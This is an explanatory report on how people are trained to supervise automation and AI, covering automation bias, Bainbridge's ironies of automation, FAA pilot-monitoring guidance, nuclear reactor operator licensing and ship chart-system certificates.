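# Training people to supervise automation and AI under pressure

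## What supervising a machine demands, and what counts as a formal curriculum

Automation moves people from doing a task to supervising a machine that does it. An autopilot holds an aircraft's course, a control system runs a chemical plant, and software marks suspicious areas on a medical scan, but a person remains responsible for the result. In this report, a supervisor is someone whose job is to watch a machine's output, judge it, and correct or overrule it. Some machines act until somebody stops them, while others, called decision aids, alert, diagnose or recommend and leave the decision to a person. Some professions, including airline flying, train people for this work and test them in it.

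Research on this subject predates modern AI. By 1950 psychologists were already measuring how long people can watch a display on which little happens. The subject has become more important because lawmakers now treat human supervision as a safeguard. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define such oversight as people deliberately monitoring a system and intervening to reduce the risks of its use. They add that an organisation has to assign people to this role and train them for it.

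### The task in four steps

The supervisor must know what the machine should be doing, watch what it does, notice any difference, and intervene in the time left. For example, a driver is following satellite navigation to a friend's house north of the city. She knows that the route runs north. As she listens to the directions, she also reads the road signs, which show that she is heading south because she picked a street of the same name in another town. The last exit before a long stretch of motorway is 400 metres ahead, so she has less than fifteen seconds to change lanes.

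The navigation device in this example works correctly but is set to the wrong destination, and only someone who knows the right one can notice the error. Supervisors of more complicated machines need the same knowledge in a more exacting form. Specialists call this mode awareness, which means knowing what the automation is set to do and what it will do next.

Gaube and colleagues describe a similar cycle for AI, in which the overseer monitors, assesses risk, decides and intervenes. For the cycle to work, they say, the relevant information must be available, and the overseer must detect it and interpret it correctly. The overseer also needs the authority, skill and willingness to act while intervention is still feasible. Training can improve detection, interpretation and skill, but it cannot supply a missing gauge or permission to stop a production line. Gaube and colleagues also treat monitoring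 as a signal detection task, in which the overseer must separate real signs of trouble from noise. A supervisor can therefore err by missing real trouble or by intervening when nothing is wrong. Someone who overrules every output lets no machine errors through but also discards correct work.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that followed supervision step by step to see where it failed. The researchers asked 36 people to complete short programming tasks with an AI agent, a system that uses tools to carry out a series of actions with limited human direction. In some tasks the agent delivered code with a defect that the automatic checks did not catch. One such defect was that the code ignored refunds when it totalled a customer's charges. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal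 refund would, provided the participant knew the balance should then be zero.

The researchers had 71 usable cases of this kind. In 65 of them, the participant did some checking beyond the compulsory automatic checks, but in 23 the checking stayed generic, such as asking the agent to look over its own work. Participants examined a risk connected with the task's requirements in 40 cases and produced evidence that could expose the defect in 35. They recognised the defect in 30 of those and repaired it in 26. Two more defects were repaired by other routes, for a total of 28. Most of the loss therefore occurred after participants had started checking but before they recognised the defect. The tasks were short, the defects were artificial, and the share of defects repaired ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the overall rate would not carry over to other work. The pattern of losses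 is more informative than the rate because it shows that participants were checking the code but often looking at the wrong thing.

### Omission errors and commission errors

An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not warn of it. A driver makes one if her navigation device does not alert her that a flood has closed the road and she passes the warning sign without taking it in. A commission error is following a machine's recommendation even though it is wrong. The driver makes one if she obeys the device's instruction to turn into a one-way street past a no-entry sign.

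Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, studied both errors in airline pilots and traced them to automation bias, the tendency to use a machine's output in place of one's own vigilant searching and thinking. Complacency is a related fault, checking a machine less often than its reliability and the stakes warrant. A person who rarely checks a very reliable machine doing trivial work is being sensible, so this definition doesn't count them as complacent.

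An experiment Skitka reported to NASA in *Automation* shows how large the two errors can be. Eighty students performed a simplified flying task, keeping a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although they knew that the aid was fallible and that the gauges and map were always right.

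The students underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 81% when it was 94%, yet they still relied on it instead of checking for themselves, so blind faith does not explain this result. Students who had the aid also responded correctly to more events overall (about 89 of 100, against 84 for those without it). Because these were undergraduates with nothing at stake, the figures are a poor guide to how often professionals err. They do separate two things that training has to teach. People need a habit of checking without being prompted to avoid omission errors, and they need to compare a prompt with other evidence before acting on it to avoid commission errors.

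### Bainbridge's argument

Supervising a machine is hard because failures are rare, other work competes for attention, skills fade without use, and there is little time to understand the situation when something goes wrong. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge combined most of these difficulties in a single argument about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. She traces the problem to designers who regard the human operator as unreliable and automate as much as possible. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate, mainly monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

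Operators need manual skill to take over, and that skill deteriorates without practice. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new level, while an inexperienced one overshoots and makes it swing around the target. After a long period of only watching, an experienced operator may have become an inexperienced one, who will struggle to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from his own clumsy correction. He takes over because something is wrong, so he needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual.

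Diagnosis suffers in the same way. People recall knowledge easily if they use it often, and they learn how a process works by acting on it and seeing the results. Bainbridge expected trainees to understand and remember little of what they were taught in a classroom without practical exercises. She reported a concern that the first automated plants were relying on the skills of supervisors who had once run them by hand, which later generations would not have.

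An operator in manual control keeps a running picture of the plant in his head, made up of predictions and decisions he has already worked out. Building this picture takes so long that operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before taking over. A supervisor who must act at once has no time to build it, so he has to act on minimal information.

Bainbridge thought monitoring was in one respect worse, though it looks easier. Vigilance studies had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making the operator keep a log does not help, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The company installed the computer because it makes decisions faster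 than a person and takes more factors into account, so no person can check in real time that it is following its rules. The supervisor can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. If the company automated because human judgement was not good enough, the supervisor has no sound basis even for that, and Bainbridge called the task impossible.

She concluded that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training, because operators get no practice in the ordinary course of work when a system almost never needs their help. But she argued that people cannot help when a failure develops within seconds and without warning, so the response must be automatic. If engineers cannot provide an automatic response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she said, they should not build the plant.

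*Ironies of Automation* is five pages long and reports no experiment of its own. Some steps in its argument rest on studies of operators and of vigilance, others on reasoning. Later research has supplied some of the missing evidence, particularly on divided attention. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) found that complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. Alertness may also fade quickly. In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants repaired a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, and the researchers call the finding suggestive.

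*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) extends Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. Users have to approve one action after another, and after enough requests they stop paying close attention. The agent produces plans, tool calls and results faster than anyone can review them, and users lose practice in the work itself. People who learn a job with an agent from the start may never acquire the skill at all, which is a stronger version of Bainbridge's worry about later generations. This is a position paper, and its evidence on agents is early and comes partly from developers' accounts of their own work. However, the mechanisms it describes are the same as in older forms of automation, where the evidence for them is stronger.

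### Five tests for a formal curriculum

"Training" can mean a half-hour video or years of simulator sessions. In this report, training counts as a formal curriculum if it passes all five of the following tests. The tests are the report's own, not a regulator's standard.

1. A rule or a licence requires it.
2. Its written objectives concern supervising the machine.
3. Trainees practise while the machine fails.
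4. Trainees can fail a performance test.
5. Training and testing recur.

The first test's requirement protects the training when an employer is short of time or money. The second test excludes courses that teach people only to operate a machine, because someone can know every menu of a program and still not recognize a wrong result.

The third test follows from Bainbridge's point that knowledge of a process comes from acting on it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives it some independent support by counting training with known-wrong cases as part of an overseer's competence. The programming experiment offers a little evidence too. Participants repaired 10 of 36 hidden defects before seeing their results halfway through, and 18 of 35 afterwards. The clearest change was that they recognised more of the defects, though they did not check more often. Practice may explain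 the gain, but so may suspicion, since one participant said the first results had suggested that the questions might contain a trap. The practice belongs in training sessions because, as Bainbridge warned, operators would stop trusting a working computer that was artificially made to fail more often to keep them alert. No instructor can simulate unknown faults, so she concluded that training for extreme situations has to teach general strategies rather than specific responses.

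A performance test is necessary because people judge their own supervision badly. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants left 43 hidden defects unrepaired, and in 34 of those cases they had rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Most of them would have passed if the only requirement had been attendance or a self-declaration of competence.

The fifth test addresses skill decay, the loss of an ability through lack of practice. A supervisor who qualified on a reliable machine may not see a serious failure for years, so a single examination at the start becomes a less reliable measure of what that person can do. Recurrent training repeats the practice and the assessment at fixed intervals after qualification.

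The five tests establish whether a profession has a programme of the right kind, but judging whether that programme makes supervisors better requires evidence about their performance. A programme that passes all five tests can still teach badly, and an employer can teach well even if no rule requires it to.

General AI literacy, or knowing how AI systems work, where they fail and how to use them, could pass the first and last tests, because a law can require a course and an employer can repeat it every year. It cannot pass the middle three. Its objectives cover AI systems in general, whereas an objective about supervision has to name a machine, an output and a standard for rejecting that output. Practice with a failing machine also requires a particular machine and a particular job. A lesson on how chatbots invent references teaches trainees that failures happen, but does not make them find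 one while other work is waiting. Trainees can fail a quiz on AI concepts, but the quiz measures recall, not whether they catch an error in time. A course that added all three would be training in supervising a particular machine rather than general AI literacy.

In the programming experiment, skill in the programming language predicted who would repair the hidden defects, but experience with AI agents did not. The skill comparison included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

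Article 4 of the EU's AI Act addresses AI literacy without requiring tested competence. The European Commission's *AI Literacy Questions and Answers* explains that the article creates no obligation to measure what employees know. The amended text, published on the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's *AI literacy* page, does not require companies to guarantee any specific level of AI literacy in any individual.

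## What airline pilots are taught about watching and overruling automation

Airline pilots spend most of a flight supervising automation. *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), an audit report by the US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, says that senior officials at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, estimate that pilots use automated systems 90% of the time. The officials added that no industry-wide analysis had confirmed this figure. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), also known as Advisory Circular 120-123, is in effect a syllabus for this supervisory work. The FAA wrote it mainly for airlines that fly jets with two or more pilots, and for the centres that train their crews.

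One of the two pilots is the pilot flying and the other is the pilot monitoring, though they can swap roles during a flight. The pilot flying controls the aircraft's path and speed, either by hand or through the autopilot. The pilot monitoring keeps track of the aircraft and air traffic control's instructions, and must be ready to intervene. Both must supervise the automation by watching where it is taking the aircraft. The FAA wants the pilot flying to stay engaged in flying even when the autopilot is on, and to hand over control before starting any distracting task. It warns airlines against policies that cover only how to use the automation, because these can shift responsibility for the flightpath from the pilots to the machine.

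### A turn in the wrong direction

One FAA example covers most of the syllabus. After the crew changes something in the flight management system, the computer that stores the planned route and guides the autopilot along it, the pilot flying expects a level right turn at constant speed. Instead, the aircraft starts to roll left, the engines gain power and the nose comes up. The pilot immediately disconnects the autopilot and the autothrottle, which sets engine power, and flies the aircraft back to the intended path and speed by hand.

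The pilot recognises the left turn as an error only because he had already predicted a right turn, just as the driver in the earlier example knew that her route ran north. The FAA similarly describes monitoring as keeping a mental model of what the aircraft should be doing, comparing it with the instruments, and acting on any difference.

The FAA calls the wrong turn an unintended autoflight state, which means that the automation is controlling the aircraft's direction, speed or height in a way the pilots did not intend. The cause could be a typing error, a setting that the crew misunderstood or a faulty sensor, and the pilot cannot tell which in the first few seconds. The FAA therefore says that crews should be able to return the system to its previous state or disconnect it first, then analyse the anomaly and choose another way to continue. Acting first partly addresses Bainbridge's point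 that a supervisor who must act at once has no time to build a full picture of the situation, because the pilot needs to know only where the aircraft should be going and how to fly it there.

During the recovery, the pilot flying controls the path, while the pilot monitoring first watches the path and only then helps to correct the settings. Without this division, both could be studying the computer with no one watching the aircraft.

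Sometimes it is better to leave some or all of the automation on. In another of the FAA's examples, the automation fails to hold the planned descent, and the pilot switches to a simpler autopilot mode that holds a chosen rate of descent. In a third, the aircraft sinks slightly below its approach path and loses speed, but a wind-shear warning sounds, the automation switches to its escape commands, and the pilot decides not to interfere. Pilots therefore have to learn to recognize when the automation is working correctly even though its behavior is unexpected.

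The FAA also wants crews to train for failures of the automation and of the sensors that feed it. It recommends including partial failures, failures that are hard to assess and conditions that no checklist covers. It accepts that no course can cover every malfunction, so it asks that pilots learn to recognise the results of a failure and intervene. Bainbridge reached much the same conclusion about training for unknown faults.

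### Knowing the mode

An autopilot has different modes for tasks such as holding a heading, following a stored route or climbing to a chosen altitude. Short labels on the pilots' displays, called flight mode annunciations, show which modes are active. The FAA expects pilots to select modes correctly, interpret the labels, anticipate what each mode will do next, and correct a mode that is wrong or unexpected.

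One of its learning objectives shows how much pilots may have to work out beyond what a mode's label tells them. In some modes the automation holds the aircraft's speed by raising or lowering the nose, and in others by changing engine power. A pilot who confuses the two will wrongly predict what the aircraft will do. For example, if the nose is controlling speed, extra power will make the aircraft climb instead of accelerate.

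In *ACT ARC Recommendation 16-4*, the Air Carrier Training Aviation Rulemaking Committee, an industry forum that the FAA had set up, criticised existing courses for teaching pilots to enter data, change modes and carry out routine tasks in a tightly scripted way. The committee wanted pilots to read the mode labels together with the state of the aircraft and work out what would happen next.

The FAA recommends that pilots keep track of modes by mentally flying the aircraft while the autopilot or the other pilot is flying it, checking the labels after every change they select, and checking both labels and instruments again after any distraction. It also recommends that when a pilot returns from a break, a colleague brief him on the current modes and where the aircraft is going.

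Many airlines also have pilots call out mode changes. The FAA notes that, in some airlines' experience, calling out every change works well until the workload rises, and then crews stop doing it. This means crews lose the callouts when they most need them, so some airlines ask for callouts only when a change is unexpected or comes at a critical moment, such as an abandoned landing.

Other airlines teach a fixed sequence for changes to the flight management system: Confirm, Activate, Monitor, Intervene. In the case of the wrong turn, the pilot entering the new route would first show it to his colleague, and they would confirm it together. He would then activate it, and both would watch the labels and the aircraft's movement. If the aircraft rolled left, they would already be watching it and would have agreed that it should go right.

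### Typing errors and reasonableness checks

Much of what looks like an automation fault begins with a wrong entry. Common errors include wrong weights, wrong flight plans, faulty calculations and figures copied incorrectly. The FAA cites a 2015 document by the International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, in which pilots had failed to notice 44% of the input or usage errors in one sample. A single sample cannot establish how often this happens across the industry, but it suggests that pilots cannot count on noticing their own errors.

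The FAA recommends teaching crews what these errors look like before teaching procedures for catching them. Instructors should concentrate on the errors with the worst consequences, and pilots should learn to cross-check each other as well as the machine.

A central technique is the reasonableness check, in which pilots quickly compare the machine's output with what they would expect from other knowledge. The FAA suggests teaching rules of thumb and ballpark figures so that an implausible number stands out. In the case of the wrong turn, a pilot who knew that the next point on the route lay to the right could have looked at the map display before activating the change and seen that the line led left.

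A reasonableness check finds only gross errors. It would catch a route that leads the wrong way but probably not one that is a degree out. However, it is still useful when the supervisor cannot repeat the computer's work. In Bainbridge's account, such a supervisor can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. The check turns that judgement into a definite task, with figures to compare and a set time to compare them.

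How a pilot handles a suspicious figure depends on the time available. The FAA suggests that a crew at the gate can check doubtful take-off figures against several other sources. A crew that doubts a calculation shortly before starting its descent might drop it and use a simpler, more cautious plan. In either case, working out what is wrong must not distract the pilots from the flightpath. The FAA expects airlines to specify when crews should make these checks, for example before departure, descent and approach.

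### Managing attention

The Air Carrier Training Aviation Rulemaking Committee quotes an industry document which concluded that telling pilots to pay more attention will not change how they behave. The document instead recommends teaching them that the risk of leaving the planned path rises at predictable points in every flight. A pilot who knows these points can arrange other work around them.

The FAA adopted this approach. Pilots should learn which phases of flight are most vulnerable, including those that leave little time to correct a deviation, such as a turn or a change of altitude close to the ground. They should keep these phases as free of other tasks as possible. They also need practice in switching between tasks, so that reading a chart or sending a message does not keep their eyes off the flightpath for long. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency when people had competing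 tasks.

Sometimes the airline's own procedures cause the distraction. The FAA describes an airline that required an announcement to passengers whenever the aircraft climbed or descended through 10,000 feet. New altitude instructions and radio frequency changes were likely at the same moment, so the announcement distracted one pilot when both needed to pay attention. The airline reviewed the procedure and abolished it, which was more effective than training pilots to manage their attention would have been.

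The eCFR's *Flight Operations*, part of the US government's online edition of federal regulations, also forbids crews to do anything unnecessary for the safe operation of the aircraft during critical phases of flight, which are taxiing, take-off, landing and all other flight below 10,000 feet except cruise. Crews may not eat meals or chat during these phases, and airlines may not require them to do paperwork or make calls about passengers' connections.

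Pilots must also watch each other's attention. A colleague who falls silent, misses a required callout or fixates on one task may have stopped monitoring. The FAA wants airlines to train pilots to recognise these signs in either role. The Air Carrier Training Aviation Rulemaking Committee reports that research suggests pilots monitor better if they have learned about human limitations and practised ways of dealing with them. It gives no figures, so the size of the benefit is unclear.

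### From a callout to taking control

If the pilot flying does not correct a problem, the pilot monitoring must make sure it is corrected. The FAA recommends that the pilot monitoring first call out the deviation, then suggest a correction, and finally take the controls if necessary to prevent an accident.

The FAA illustrates this with an approach to a runway. A scale on the instruments shows how far the aircraft is above or below the glidepath, the slope it should follow down to the runway. The pilot monitoring calls "One dot high," meaning one mark above the glidepath. Normally the pilot flying replies that he is correcting and promptly does so. Under the 2-challenge rule, if he does not respond to two challenges in a row, the pilot monitoring announces "I have control, going around," takes over and abandons the landing.

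Under the rule, the pilot monitoring only has to count two unanswered challenges, rather than decide during the approach whether the other pilot is ill, confused or merely slow to answer. The FAA leaves it to each airline to set the exact conditions, including how large a deviation calls for a challenge.

An agreed rule also helps with authority, which Gaube and colleagues list among the things an overseer needs. Federal regulations in the eCFR give the captain full authority over the rest of the crew, but the captain often flies while a more junior first officer monitors. With the rule, both pilots know in advance when the first officer should take control. The FAA recommends that crews rehearse this handover, with the first officer taking over and the captain immediately becoming the pilot monitoring.

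That switch is hard to do well. Accident and incident analyses have found cases in which both pilots ended up flying and nobody was monitoring. The FAA explains that the pilot who takes over has decided to do so and knows his new role, while the other may be startled and still trying to work out why he lost the controls. For a planned handover, it recommends that the pilot giving up the controls tell the other pilot to take them, the other confirm that he has them, and the first repeat this and look to make sure.

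In the wrong-turn example, the pilot flying reacted at once, so his colleague didn't need to intervene. If the pilot flying were instead looking down at the computer, the pilot monitoring might call out that the aircraft was turning left when the route went right. If that had no effect, he would suggest disconnecting the autopilot and turning right. If the pilot flying still did nothing, the pilot monitoring would announce that he had control, disconnect the automation and fly the aircraft back to its path. He might have time for all three steps high above flat country, but near a mountain he might have to take over almost immediately. The FAA therefore wants pilots to learn to judge how severe a situation is and how long they can safely wait.

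### What the law requires

The circular is not binding; the FAA presents it as one acceptable way to meet existing rules and will consider others. Those rules require airlines to train pilots in manual flying, managing automated systems, monitoring, and managing the aircraft's energy (its combination of speed, height and engine thrust). An airline can therefore teach mode awareness another way or replace the 2-challenge rule with something similar, but it must still train pilots in monitoring.

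The law on monitoring is one sentence long. Section 121.544 in the eCFR, whose current wording dates from June 2024, requires any pilot who sits at the controls without flying to carry out monitoring duties according to the airline's manual. The section doesn't specify procedures for callouts or takeovers, but if the manual does, the airline's pilots must follow them.

Other rules require airlines to provide this training and repeat it. The eCFR's *Training program* requires an airline to establish a training programme and get the FAA's approval before using it. Another eCFR provision requires every programme to include recurrent ground and flight training. AOPA, the US association of aircraft owners and pilots, reported that a 2013 rule would require airlines to conduct all flight training in full flight simulators. In a simulator, crews can practise a wrong turn near the ground without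 endangering anyone.

Captains face the most frequent checks in these rules. LegalFix's *Proficiency checks*, an unofficial copy of the regulations, requires captains to have passed a proficiency check within the previous 12 months and to have completed either another check or a simulator course within the previous six. A separate rule, in a copy published by CustomsMobile, requires captains to repeat flight training every six months, although a proficiency check can take its place. A pilot who has not met these requirements cannot fly passengers as captain. The requirements are a much stronger guarantee than a certificate of attendance, provided that the check tests monitoring.

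Traditional checks may not test how well pilots supervise automation. The Air Carrier Training Aviation Rulemaking Committee observed that the regulations tend to focus more on performing separate manoeuvres correctly than on the problems crews meet while managing a real flight. European regulators and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, have a scheme called evidence-based training that moves away from fixed manoeuvres. Its instructors grade pilots on a set of competencies.

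### Where the syllabus came from

The FAA published its circular on flight path management 26 years after one of its teams reported weaknesses in how crews managed automation and kept track of their situation. *Update on U.S. Flight Path Management Advisory Circular* (2022), a paper that the United States presented to ICAO's assembly, traces the history from that 1996 report. In September 2013 a joint working group of authorities, industry and researchers updated the report and recommended new guidance on automation training. The FAA set up the Air Carrier Training Aviation Rulemaking Committee in January 2014, and the circular draws on recommendations that the committee issued from 2015.

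According to the DOT Office of Inspector General, the 2013 group identified reliance on automation and weaknesses in pilots' manual flying and awareness of speed and altitude. The Air Carrier Training Aviation Rulemaking Committee adds that the group found training programmes typically did not teach crews explicitly how to deal with departures from the planned path, and offered little on known "automation surprises" or unfamiliar situations. The circular now covers both subjects.

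The industry used the term "pilot not flying" until 2003, when the FAA promoted "pilot monitoring," arguing that a title should describe what somebody does. It took much longer to decide what the monitoring pilot should learn. The committee wrote in 2016 that enough information had only recently emerged to help airlines train pilots in what monitoring means.

Accidents made the committee's work urgent. It named three as the clearest examples of inadequate monitoring: Colgan Air flight 3407, Air France flight 447 and Asiana Airlines flight 214. It said that in each accident the crew failed to observe and respond to a critical event affecting the flightpath, and that poor procedures and training contributed.

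Asiana 214 crashed short of the runway at San Francisco in July 2013. According to the DOT Office of Inspector General's summary of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation, the crew did not properly understand the aircraft's automation, let the speed drop because they were monitoring badly, and failed to abandon the landing correctly. These failures closely match the circular's lessons on mode awareness, monitoring and intervention. The following month, UPS flight 1354 crashed at Birmingham, Alabama. The NTSB found that neither pilot had monitored the altitude during the final approach.

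The DOT Office of Inspector General also cites a 1994 NTSB study that found monitoring errors in 31 of 37 US airline accidents. The board had selected major accidents that involved the flight crew, so the proportion cannot be generalized to all accidents. Such studies also leave out the flights on which pilots monitored just as badly but landed safely, or caught an error in time. They are good reasons to teach monitoring, but they cannot show how many accidents the teaching prevents.

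### What the auditors found

In November 2013, the FAA issued *Qualification, Service, and Use of Crewmembers and Aircraft Dispatchers*, a rule that required airlines to include monitoring in the scenario-based flight training they already had to provide. At the request of members of Congress, the DOT Office of Inspector General then examined whether the FAA was making sure that pilots learned to use and monitor automation. Its auditors visited nine airlines, picked at random from 81, and found that only five of the 19 initial simulator training plans they reviewed specifically mentioned pilot monitoring.

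An instructor can teach monitoring without using the term, and nine airlines are a small sample. But when the auditors asked the airlines how they covered monitoring, eight of the nine pointed to their courses in crew resource management, which teach teamwork, leadership and decision-making. The auditors considered this insufficient, citing a 2014 industry report that found such courses gave pilots little guidance on managing attention when several tasks compete for it. After the Colgan crash, the NTSB had also concluded that pilots needed specific training in active monitoring, which the airline's resource management course had not provided.

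The auditors' more serious finding was about testing. The FAA maintained that its standards covered monitoring, but the auditors found that the standards required pilots to monitor only certain items during take-off and approach. FAA inspectors told the auditors they did not know how to assess whether a pilot was monitoring the state of the aircraft, apart from listening for callouts. A pilot can make every callout on time without taking in what it means. Industry experts suggested better measures, such as whether a pilot notices a changed autopilot setting or a deviation from the flightpath.

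The 2013 rule had left this gap open, since it required airlines to train monitoring but not to evaluate it. Airlines also had until 2019 to comply. The auditors recommended that the FAA define metrics for training and evaluating monitoring. They noted the belief of those involved in the 2014 report that pilots concentrate on the skills on which somebody will assess them. (A second recommendation concerned manual flying.)

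In December 2015, the FAA partly agreed with the recommendation. It promised guidance on the duties of the pilot monitoring by the end of January 2017, but rejected metrics as the basis for training. The DOT Office of Inspector General replied that defining duties could not replace setting measurable tasks, and listed the recommendation as open and unresolved in its January 2016 audit.

The FAA's advice has since gone further. A separate circular on standard procedures now has a chapter on pilot monitoring. The FAA's 2022 circular, which its website lists as active, recommends that airlines train and check pilots on monitoring, including attention, intervention and reasonableness checks. The FAA also wants airlines to teach their instructors how to evaluate monitoring, which partly answers the auditors' complaint.

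The circular still contains no common measure of good monitoring. An airline that follows it will assess whether its pilots watch the automation properly, but must decide for itself what counts as a failure. Two airlines could therefore reach different verdicts on a pilot who took ten seconds to notice a wrong turn.

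## How training is made compulsory: nuclear operators, ship navigators and missile crews

US airlines must train pilots to monitor the automation, but each airline decides how slowly a pilot can react and still pass. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wants its examiners to decide what counts as failing before a test begins. It licenses reactor operators individually, and anyone who fails the examination cannot take charge of a reactor's controls. International shipping relies on certificates from a standard course, while the US armed forces train and judge their own missile crews. Training is compulsory in all these systems, but they differ greatly in what it guarantees about the person at the controls.

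### The nuclear operator's licence

A reactor has automatic systems that shut it down or start emergency cooling when a measurement crosses a set limit. Operators run the plant, check that these systems work properly, and step in if they do not. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Operators' Licenses* (1987), usually known as 10 CFR Part 55, requires a licence for anyone who handles the controls that directly affect a reactor's power. Anyone who directs the operators needs a senior licence. Trainees may handle the controls only when a licensed operator is present and directing them.

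Applicants must show that they have completed their plant's training. The simplest way is to complete an NRC-approved programme that follows a "systems approach to training". The plant first analyses the job and uses the analysis to set learning objectives, which describe what trainees should be able to do after the course. It then designs and delivers the course, tests whether trainees have mastered the objectives, and later revises the course based on how they perform at work.

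The NRC's *Operator Licensing Examination Standards for Power Reactors* illustrates this with a single task, in which an operator has to start a certain pump if pressure falls below 1,400 pounds per square inch (psi). The example covers only the examination, but the steps that would lead up to it are easy to imagine.

The plant's analysts would list the task among the operator's duties and work out what it involves. The operator has to notice the falling pressure, remember the limit, and know which pump to start and how. The analysts would also establish how far pressure could fall before a delay in starting the pump became dangerous. If that point were 1,200 psi, the learning objective would be to start the pump after pressure dropped below 1,400 psi and before it reached 1,200. Trainees would learn in class why the pump matters. In the simulator, an instructor would then create a leak,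 and trainees would practise finding it and starting the pump while other alarms sounded.

In the examination, the leak would appear during a simulated shift, and the examiners would note the pressure at which the applicant started the pump. According to the NRC, they need the lower limit as well as the upper one, because otherwise an operator could wait until pressure reached zero and still have obeyed the instruction. The NRC therefore tells examiners to agree in advance on what counts as failing a critical task, and suggests that they ask how somebody could fail it. After the examination, the plant would have to monitor how its licensed operators dealt with falling pressure at work. If they often started the pump late, it would have to change the course.

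The standards also discourage operators from relying on the automatic safety systems. If an applicant handles an event badly and the protection system shuts down the reactor when the right response would have made this unnecessary, the examiners record a significant deficiency, even though the reactor is safe. This directly tests whether applicants supervise the automation rather than wait for it to correct their mistakes.

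Before applying, trainees must each have carried out at least five significant control manipulations that affect the reactor's power or its reactivity, a measure of how the chain reaction is changing. They can do this at the plant or on a simulator that reproduces the plant's control room and lets them use its procedures. They then have to pass a written examination and an operating test, which consists of a walk-through of individual tasks and a set of simulator scenarios. NRC slides suggest that a typical class prepares for up to 18 months.

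Applicants who fail can apply again after two months. They must wait six months after a second failure and two years after any further failure. Each time, their employer must state what extra training they have had, so they cannot keep retaking the test until they get an easier one.

The licence is valid only for the plant named in it. According to the eCFR, an operator at a power reactor must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter to keep the licence active. Section 55.59 of the rules also requires operators to requalify continually, in cycles of no more than two years, with an operating test every year and a written examination in each cycle. Operators must therefore demonstrate their skill repeatedly, as airline captains do.

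Plants can write their own examinations and mark the written papers, which gives them an incentive to be lenient. The NRC limits this by approving the examinations before anyone takes them and holding plants to its own criteria. It also gives its staff guidance on reviewing whether a plant's training programme follows the systems approach.

A weakness of the systems approach is that every later step depends on the first, the job analysis. If the analysts overlook a task, the plant will not teach it, and the examination will probably not test it. The analysis can also go out of date. The NRC notes that its examination methods rest largely on the work people do at existing reactors, whereas newer designs will probably use different technology and different numbers of staff. The job of an operator who rarely touches the controls of a highly automated reactor needs a new analysis, and shortening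 the old course would be a poor substitute.

The regulations for these newer plants keep the systems approach. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Training, examination, and proficiency program* requires it for operators' initial training. A separate provision, *Generally licensed reactor operator training, examination, and proficiency programs*, covers self-reliant-mitigation facilities, which are designed to limit an accident without help from operators. Even these plants must provide initial and continuing training and run an examination programme. This is consistent with Bainbridge's argument that the most successful automation may need the most training.

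### What Three Mile Island changed

In March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and the reactor began losing cooling water. A light in the control room suggested the valve had closed. The operators believed the system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted.

The NRC's action plan of May 1980 included long-term improvements to simulators. In November it published a clarification of the plan, which it describes as covering measures to upgrade operators' training, licensing, education and experience. The present licensing rules followed in 1987. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Training and qualification of nuclear power plant personnel* required plants to use the systems approach for other staff as well by November 1993. These include shift supervisors, shift technical advisors and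 maintenance technicians, whose mistakes can leave an operator with a faulty machine or a misleading gauge.

The operators evidently could not diagnose the fault, but the accident is poor evidence that training alone would have prevented it. The light showed only that the control system had signalled the valve to close, not that the valve had closed. A better indicator would have helped even a badly trained crew. With better training, the operators might also have compared the light with other instruments and worked out that water was escaping, a reasonableness check that pilots learn. Both explanations are plausible, so a sensible regulator would improve both the indicators and the training.

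It is also hard to tell how much the reforms have achieved. All commercial plants must have licensed operators, so there is no unlicensed group for comparison. Reactor accidents are too rare for comparing their numbers before and after 1980 to reveal much, and the industry changed equipment and procedures in the same years. Licensing does ensure that each operator has handled a range of simulated faults to a standard set in advance. This is strong evidence that operators can handle those faults, but only indirect evidence of how they would handle an accident that nobody thought to simulate.

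### A certificate for electronic charts

Many ships navigate with an electronic chart display and information system, or ECDIS, instead of paper charts. It shows the ship's position on a digital chart and can sound an alarm when the ship is heading for shallow water. The officer on watch has to set a safety contour, a line on the chart that marks the edge of water deep enough for the ship. The alarm may come too late if the contour is too shallow, and it will keep sounding in safe water if the contour is too deep.

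The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, requires officers to take a generic ECDIS course. Offshore Energy's *MAIB* quotes the head of Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB) as saying that shipowners, and the countries where ships are registered, decide whether officers also need a course on the particular model they will use. Different makes can have different menus and alarms, so an officer may hold a valid certificate and still be new to the system on his ship. A nuclear operator's licence, by contrast, does not allow him to work at another plant.

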